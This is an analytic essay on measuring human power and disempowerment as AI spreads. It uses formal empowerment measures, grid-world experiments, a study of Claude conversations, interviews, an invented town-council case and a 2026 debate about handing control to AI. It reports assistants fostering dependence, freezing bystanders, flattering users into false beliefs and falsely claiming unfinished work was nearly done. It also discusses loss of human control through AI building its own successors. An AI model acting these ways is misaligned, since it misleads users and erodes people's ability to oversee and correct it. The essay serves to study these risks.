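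Oberman's model also lets reliance grow with use. Someone who asks for driving directions may stop checking them because they are usually right, and a year later be unable to work out the route alone. A system that earns approval in each round can gain by encouraging this reliance, but only if the relationship will last long enough. In one worked example, the system's best policy is to build up reliance in a session of sixteen rounds but never in a session of fifteen. A company that checked the system's influence only once, at launch, would not foresee the growing reliance.

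Of these measures, this one comes closest to recording secure ability, and it would show a loss of control that the baker's results concealed. But it misses the baker's real gains, which is the opposite fault to that of Heitzig and Potham's measure. Under Oberman's assumptions, the worst advice is never better than none, so following advice can never raise what a person can guarantee. Oberman does allow for such gains in a separate index of disempowerment, which gives credit for a benevolent adviser.

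The worst case may also be unrealistically bad. The company might never send some of the messages Oberman allows for, perhaps because a court would punish it. The model leaves out changes in what a person wants, and it always uses how well they could do without help at the start as the baseline, though their unaided skill may fade. An analyst would do best to report both what the baker can do while the assistant helps her and what she could still do if it turned against her in ways its maker could get away with. The difference between the two is the part of her ability that depends on the company's cooperation.

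### Whether a person's own actions make the difference

The measure in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* concerns influence rather than goals. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information between what an agent does over the next few steps and the state of the world afterwards. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With H for the number of steps,

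E = I(the agent's actions over H steps; the state after H steps).

I stands for mutual information here, not for Heitzig and Potham's individual power.

Suppose the baker contests half of the refusals she gets from the bank. A year ago, the loan officer reversed every refusal she contested and let the others stand. Anyone who knew whether she had contested a refusal would have known the result, so her actions carried one bit of information about it. Now the software reverses half of all refusals, regardless of whether she contests them. Her actions carry no information about the result, so her effective empowerment in this matter is zero.

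A measure of reachable states would miss this loss, because the bank could either uphold or reverse a refusal last year and can still do either now. Researchers have used such measures to keep AI systems from causing side effects such as breaking a vase or blocking a door. The measures count a state as reachable even if reaching it depends entirely on what someone else does. Effective empowerment depends on whether the agent's own actions affect which state comes about. Heitzig and Potham's measure would also detect the change at the bank. With an exponent of 2, the baker's score in this matter would fall from one bit to minus one.

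The paper applies the idea to a *bystander*, someone who shares an environment with an AI assistant that works for someone else. An assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds where a user, a bystander and an assistant shared a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal square, scored a point on reaching it and then got a new goal. The researchers trained the assistant either to increase the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account. The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and counted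 those in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push a box next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull a box next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates ran from 27% to 96%, and a more capable assistant did not always do more damage. In the last row, the two kinds of training had very different effects. The researchers suspect that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it gained little from freezing the bystander.

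In the layouts with the largest losses, some assistants blocked the bystander's goal square or stood in a narrow gap. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not have helped the user. The measure counts this as disempowerment because its baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing. Lukes, who counts inaction as a possible exercise of power, might still call this disempowerment. But the percentages depend on the choice of baseline, so they are not estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders. The grid is also far simpler than any real setting, and the bystander never learned to respond to the assistant.

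In a further test, the researchers trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals.

The experiment's best feature for judging AI influence is that it scores the two people separately. If we looked only at the user, the assistant would appear to make people more powerful. The same approach could show that a bank's software gives the bank more power while customers lose their influence over it.

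Effective empowerment would still not distinguish Ilse from Nora, because the calculation takes the assistant's policy as given, as Heitzig and Potham's does. It also has a fault of its own, which is that, taken literally, it commits the exercise fallacy by ignoring options an agent never uses. The paper illustrates the measure with two agents in locked rooms and attributes more empowerment to the one that has a key, even if that agent chooses not to leave. This is true of an older measure, called *empowerment*, which takes the largest mutual information that any way of acting could produce. Effective empowerment instead uses the way the agent actually acts, so a key that its owner never uses adds nothing.

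### Losses that users may not notice

We have not yet learned much about actual people from any of these calculations. *Who's in Charge?* is a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

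The definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities". Suppose a woman who cares about a local forest has no time to comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an assistant to write her comment. If the comment doesn't express her position, the researchers count her as disempowered, because what was sent in her name was not what she valued. An inventory of her abilities would show no loss, because she can still write her own comments, and might even show a gain, because with the assistant she can produce them in seconds. Since the definition concerns outcomes, the researchers also don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

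A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. When the researchers compared the second model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level.

Severe potential was rare. Its most common form was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development.

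The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had actually occurred, such as regret or decisions based on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote something like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the assistant.

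To see whether users minded, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations more favorably than average when there was moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and also when there were signs that Claude had actually distorted their beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that Claude had distorted users' value judgments or actions, presumably because many of those signs were expressions of regret.

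This is the best evidence so far that users' satisfaction is not a substitute for measuring power. It also comes closest to testing Lukes's third dimension, in which power works by shaping what people believe and want. It still faces Polsby's objection to Lukes. The researchers can identify a false belief without asking the user, but they rely largely on the user's later regret to show that a value is not the user's own. If an assistant changed a user's values so thoroughly that the user never regretted it, the researchers would not detect the change.

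The results also don't show that anyone was using power on purpose. The most common way Claude risked distorting people's view of reality was by agreeing with them too readily, and users often asked for that agreement.

The study would miss what happened to the baker at the bank. By its definition, a person can be situationally empowered even in prison, provided they see their position clearly and act on their own values within it. The baker knows how little she can do about the software, values her independence, and has looked for another lender, so by this definition she has lost nothing. The researchers accept that structural losses are different, and say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A low rate of situational disempowerment in their data is therefore no evidence that people are keeping control of institutions.

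### What users say they have gained

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports what 51 daily chatbot users said about their experiences with AI. Researchers from Google and the consultancy Gemic studied 18 people in the United States, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Germany between April and July 2025. The main participants recorded three noteworthy experiences with AI in a video diary. The researchers then interviewed people for about two hours each at home or at work, and spoke to twelve of them again later. In each country, they also interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, who could say whether the participant's account matched what others saw. They coded the material into 315 observations.

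People most often reported a gain in *agency*, by which the researchers mean the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. They described five kinds of gain: getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, handling their emotions, dealing with other people, and finding their way through complex systems and institutions. Gains of the last kind, called *structural*, were less common than the others. For example, a man in Singapore whose son is autistic said he could now judge whether a clinician was any good.

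These gains mattered more to people than the assistant's mistakes. An American business owner asked a chatbot to create a presentation for investors, and it kept telling her that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, the chatbot failed, and she had to create the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

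Many of the same people felt they had no say over where AI was taking society. A German participant spoke of powerlessness and said, "I can't stop it." The researchers asked about both ability and control, so the study shows a gain in ability alongside a lack of control, but it doesn't show that people had lost control they once had. Few actors or teachers could have stopped a major new technology in 1995 either. To find a loss, researchers would have to ask about something people used to be able to change, such as a bank's decision, and compare the answers over time.

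Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that people can feel more capable without being more capable. Some of the gains may be illusory, and others may last only as long as the person keeps using the assistant. Several participants worried about this. One American, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. The sample was also small, and the researchers chose people who already used AI heavily, so we can't use it to estimate how common such gains are.

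People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. One American woman, who had several jobs and had lost touch with her friends and family, called her chatbot a trainer, a nutritionist and a big sister. She credited it with helping her reverse her prediabetes, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. If her account is right, these were real gains in power-to. But she had few other places to turn, so a company that changed or withdrew the chatbot could harm her greatly. An American salesman, who described less dramatic gains, moved to a rival chatbot as soon as ChatGPT got stuck, so what he could do depended less on any one company. Ranking people by how empowered they felt would place her above him, but it wouldn't show how much more she had to lose.

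Users' own reports can contradict the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* Some Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies told the assistant that it had opened their eyes. An interviewer who asked them about their agency would probably have recorded a gain in clear thinking, while the transcript analysis recorded a loss. The German participant who felt powerless is the reverse case. She complained of a lack of control, but she seemed to understand her situation well, so it would not count as a loss under the transcript study's definition.

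### Who still takes part in a decision

All of this evidence is about individuals, but people hold much of their control together. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest looking at decisions instead, and recommend that organisations and governments track how many members of *decisive coalitions* are human. In voting theory, a decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. At the baker's branch, the loan officer and his manager might once have formed one. If a regulator had kept such a record for every bank, it would have seen the human members disappear over several years, even though no single change looked alarming.

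Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. To do so, they would need to keep people who know how to make the decisions. A bank could switch off its software for a week and ask staff to judge the applications, to see whether any of them still can.

Counting the human members of a coalition doesn't show whether they affect its decisions, a weakness that effective empowerment could help to correct. Suppose the bank brought back a loan officer to sign every decision, and he signed whatever the software recommended. The record would show a human in the coalition again. To find out whether he makes any difference, the regulator could send him some applications with the software's recommendation reversed and see whether his decisions reversed too.

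## Reaching a verdict when ability rises and control falls: a worked case

Checking whether one loan officer makes a difference is enough to judge one kind of decision. To judge a whole institution, an analyst has to combine many such findings, and the result depends heavily on what the analyst counts. A small invented case shows this.

The council of an imaginary town could once bring about 12 outcomes, whatever outsiders wanted. Ten were ordinary, such as resurfacing a road, licensing a market stall or mending the library roof. The other two concerned how the council ran its own work. It could change its priorities mid-year, for example by moving money from roads to flood defences after a wet spring. It could also take back work it had given to someone else, as it did when a contractor stopped emptying the bins on time.

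The council then hired a company, the operator, to run its administration with an AI system. The council can now bring about the ten ordinary outcomes and 22 new ones, such as inspecting every bridge monthly and answering planning enquiries within an hour. But the system schedules everything around a plan that the council approves each January and that nobody can change until the next January. The council also can't take the work back, because the staff who used to do it have left. If the system or the operator stopped cooperating, the council could bring about only 4 of the 32 outcomes.

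### Three verdicts from the same facts

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the council chooses one outcome at a time and is sure to get it. A choice among k outcomes is then worth log₂ k bits.

| What the analyst counts | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the council's abilities | 12 outcomes, 3.58 bits | 32 outcomes, 5 bits | Gain |
| Its secure abilities | 12 outcomes, 3.58 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | Loss |
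| Outcomes on which the system or its operator can change the council's options | 0 | 28 | More exposure to power-over |

The last row has no figures in bits because it counts what somebody else can do to the council, and zero has no logarithm.

The second and third rows measure related but different things. If the operator added a hundred more services that all depended on it, the third row would rise to 128, while the council's secure abilities would stay at 4. The council would hardly be worse off, since losing those services would only return it to where it is now. Desirable power and domination work through the same processes, according to Haugaard's *Rethinking the four dimensions of power* (2012), so the 28 could belong to either.

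We can measure the operator's gain by how much more the council would pay for the system. Suppose each outcome is worth £100,000 a year to the town. When the council first considered the system, it would have paid at most £2 million a year, because the system offered 32 outcomes and the council could already manage 12 alone. At renewal, it could manage only 4 without the system, so it would pay up to £2.8 million a year for the same service. The extra £800,000 comes from the eight outcomes the council can no longer manage alone.

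The first row assumes that the operator will certainly cooperate, and the second assumes that it won't. An analyst might prefer to use a probability, as Heitzig and Potham do. By their measure, which squares each chance, a one in ten risk that cooperation will end leaves the council with

log₂(4 + 28 × 0.9²) ≈ 4.74 bits,

which is still far above 3.58. The score drops below its old level only when that chance passes about 47%. By this measure, then, the council has gained power even if the operator is almost as likely as not to walk away. That may be a fair summary of how much the council can expect to get done. It says little about the renewal, because the operator can raise its price by threatening a withdrawal that it never carries out.

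### How much the two lost outcomes would have to count

In the plain total, the 22 new outcomes outweigh the two lost ones. This follows from an axiom that Heitzig and Potham call *neutrality*, which makes a person's power depend on how many goals they can reach and how reliably, not on which goals they are. Under this axiom, losing the ability to change the plan counts as no worse than losing the ability to mend the library roof.

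An analyst who thinks otherwise can give the two lost outcomes a weight of w each and every other outcome a weight of 1:

- before: 10 + 2w
- after: 10 + 22 = 32.

The totals are equal when w is 11. If w is higher, even the plain sum of abilities falls. With w at 12, for example, the council's total drops from 34 to 32. The two weights can also differ, and the sum still falls as long as they add up to more than 22.

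A weight of 11 for each of the two lost outcomes implies that together they made up 22 of the council's original 32 points, or more than two thirds of its power. Some councillors would find that absurd. Others would point out that changing priorities and taking work back are *steering outcomes*, meaning that they affect what happens to all the others. To judge whether the weight is reasonable, the analyst could ask councillors how many new services they would give up to get the two back, preferably before anyone knows which verdict each answer would produce.

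The analyst can also give some abilities more weight, without saying so, by splitting them into more entries. If the list has a separate entry for changing the plan in each month and for taking back work from each of 12 contractors, the council had 34 abilities before and has 32 now. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could estimate what people want and give more weight to goals they are likely to have. That would probably make things worse here, because a council may want to take its work back only once in ten years but will want it very much then.

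We can avoid choosing a weight, at least for the mid-year change, by counting plans for the whole year. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) lets a goal describe a whole course of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee, so "roads until June, then flood defences" counts as a single goal. If the old council could pursue any of its ten ordinary outcomes in each half of the year, it had 10 × 10 = 100 possible plans, or 6.64 bits. The new council can choose among 32 outcomes but has to keep to its choice all year, so it has 32 plans, or 5 bits. By this measure, losing the ability to change course reduced the council's power more than the 22 new services increased it.

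The same calculation suggests that the council should ask to keep the system and reopen the plan every July. It would then have 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible plans, or 10 bits, far more than under the old arrangement. But the July revision would not reduce the council's dependence on the operator, since all but four of the outcomes would still need the operator's cooperation.

### Whether the ability view can find the loss by itself

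Morriss or Dowding could record the council's loss and still hold that power is ability. They could list the steering outcomes and give them a suitable weight. They could apply Dowding's test of varying what other people want, which the council now passes for only 4 outcomes. They could also list the operator's abilities, which now include withdrawing 28 of the council's outcomes.

A relational theorist can accept all of this and ask, as in Ilse's case, how the analyst knew to do it. The council's officers see the system working every day and would list 32 outcomes if asked what the council can do. The operator has countless abilities that don't belong in the record, such as repainting its offices. To pick out the ones that belong, the analyst has to ask what the operator can do to the council.

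The relational theorist can add that counting secure abilities misses an important difference between a refusal by the operator and a flood at its data centre. Either would reduce the council to 4 outcomes, so the council scores 2 bits against each. But only the operator can make its cooperation depend on what the council does, which lets it demand another £800,000.

This too is an ability, and a defender of the ability view can record it. The dispute is therefore about how analysts discover such facts. It matters because an analyst who never asks about the operator will report a gain of 1.42 bits.

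The ability theorist has a good reply. The relational view misses cases where someone loses control but nobody gains power over them. In a changed version of the story, the council owns its system, runs it on its own computers and needs no outsider's cooperation. Over ten years its staff retire and it doesn't replace them, and the system becomes so complicated that nobody dares to change the plan once it is running. No outsider can change the council's options, so the relational count stays at zero. Even the count of secure abilities rises, from 12 to 32. Only an analyst who had listed the two steering outcomes at the start would notice that the council has lost both.

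The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a loss of this kind on a much larger scale. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", with finance, politics and science in mind. There would be a great deal that people in that position could not change, even if nobody had power over them.

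Relational theorists could widen their search, as Lukes and Hayward do in different ways. But they would start by noticing that the council can no longer change its plan, which is a fact about its abilities.

The better starting point therefore depends on whether the council rents or owns its system. If the council rents it, an analyst who asks who could withdraw the system will see the loss almost at once, while one who lists the council's abilities may miss it for years. If the council owns the system, the analyst can find the loss by listing abilities but not by looking for somebody with power over the council, because there is nobody. Analysts seldom know in advance which case they face, and a real council may well be in both positions at once.

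### Common errors

Most of the mistakes that an analyst could make about the council leave some trace in the finished assessment.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Confusing an unused power with a lost one | The only evidence is a log with no overrides in it, and nobody has attempted an override |
| Counting resources | The assessment gives the number of software licences but not what the council can do with them |
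| Taking luck for power | Councillors like the results, and nobody has asked what would happen if the operator preferred different ones |
| Counting assisted abilities as secure | A council that rents its system gets the same score as one that owns it |
| Counting every outcome alike | The verdict reverses when somebody splits one outcome into a dozen |
| Comparing with the wrong date | The "before" figure describes today's council with the system switched off |
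| Taking influence for success | The council can adjust a great many settings, none of which affects anything it wants |
| Assuming that AI's gain is people's loss | The assessment finds a loss but describes only how capable the system is |
| Treating all power-over as domination | The finding of harm rests on the 28 alone |
| Requiring a culprit | The inquiry closes once the operator turns out to have done nothing wrong |
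| Judging the wrong party | Gains to the council's officers stand in for gains to the town's residents |

The council had 3.58 bits before it bought the system and has 5 with it, a gain of 1.42 bits. It is easy to use the wrong date and compare the 5 bits with the 2 the council would have now without the system, because that looks like a fair test. The system then appears to contribute 3 bits. The more of its own capacity the council loses, the better the system looks by this comparison. If the council could do only one thing by itself, it would have no bits without the system, and the system would appear to contribute all 5. An operator has an incentive to use this comparison in its sales material, and could do so without stating a false figure.

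Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person can have more influence without being better able to reach their goals. They prove that an assistant built to maximise *empowerment*, the older measure of how much a person's actions could affect later states, may choose a control panel with a vast number of irrelevant settings over one that lets the person reach every goal they might have. The council could score very highly on empowerment if the operator gave it a thousand ways to lay out its reports but no way to move money.

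In their other example, the operator has crossed the wires, so asking for a road produces a library and asking for a library produces a road. Anyone who watched what the town built could work out exactly what the council wanted. A measure of how much the results reveal about the council's aims would therefore be at its maximum, even though the council never gets what it wants. In simulations of random one-step environments, the measures Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared ranked the same state highest only about half the time. The researchers don't claim that any of these measures would be a safe goal to give an AI system.

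They also propose using records of how people use a system to compare how often people get what they try to get with how often they would get it by chance. The council could start this immediately and would quickly discover the crossed wires. But records from years when the operator cooperated can't show what the council could do if the operator stopped. They would also omit the requests that councillors have given up making.

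### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people, and in many cases should. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

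Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he distinguished AI governing society, which he called "a terrible idea", from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, on which he had mixed views. According to Castro, Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

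The imaginary council shows why this distinction is useful but incomplete. The council gave the system only tasks, not the government of the town, and its members kept their seats, their votes and their right to approve a plan each January. They still lost both steering outcomes. For each task, then, an analyst also needs to ask whether people can change the instructions during the work and whether they could take the work back.

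This test gives different results for Amodei's three examples. A passenger in a driverless car can pick a new destination on the way, or take a bus if the car company behaves badly. Her position would be much weaker if one company ran nearly all the cars and few people could drive. Regulators can still refuse to approve a cancer drug, provided they can judge the trials without relying on the system that designed the drug.

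Software is the hardest of the three, because AI systems are themselves software. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and speeds up work on the next model. An AI system that builds its successor is completing a task, but it may also be determining what people can change later. Amodei accepts that this may need limits. Castro reports that Amodei worries that AI systems which build new generations too autonomously could improve faster than people can control them or adapt. He is worried about losing control through a task, so the distinction between governing and completing tasks can't be the only one that matters to him.

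Mills describes an argument for handing more over to AI: once statistics show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Such results are a good reason to let the car drive, but not to let it choose the destination. The argument supports giving up authority only where keeping a human in charge makes the results worse, as it would if nervous passengers kept grabbing the wheel. In such cases people have to decide how much safety they would give up to keep control, and Amodei's remark about staying in charge implies that he would sometimes give up some.

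Amodei's rivals used firmer language. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), a follow-up report, quotes Amodei's complaint that such executives repeat slogans "without actually doing anything different in their products". Statements of principle, including Amodei's own, can't settle whether that complaint is right, but an analyst could check it by comparing what each company's customers can change, stop or take elsewhere.

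The argument was mostly about people and AI, but a handful of executives could hold all the control that humans have. Amodei wants AI to answer to "legitimate democratic processes", which is more specific than "human control". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for what the companies are building and argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with trying to replace people with machines. Voters could in principle stop the companies through legislation, though that power is weaker if legislators depend on the companies for information.

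Some critics doubted Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines *handoverism* as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future, and thinks Amodei's writing leans toward that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

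Whether Amodei privately favours a handover matters more for deciding how far to trust him than for predicting a loss of control, which could result from many separate decisions to delegate even if every executive opposed it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI to rule over people. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other. Lukes might count this belief as an example of his third dimension of power if there were evidence that somebody's power had produced it.

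Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this resignation a "silent consensus" and rejects it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than there is. This is relevant because employers who still need workers have a reason to listen to them. It is weaker evidence about institutions such as the council, which could lose the ability to change its plans even if everyone in town had a job.

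Ball also argued that people can choose to use AI to expand their abilities instead of surrendering control to it. The council did both with one contract. To expand its abilities without surrendering control, it would have had to keep some staff who could do the work and insist on a right to reopen the plan in July.
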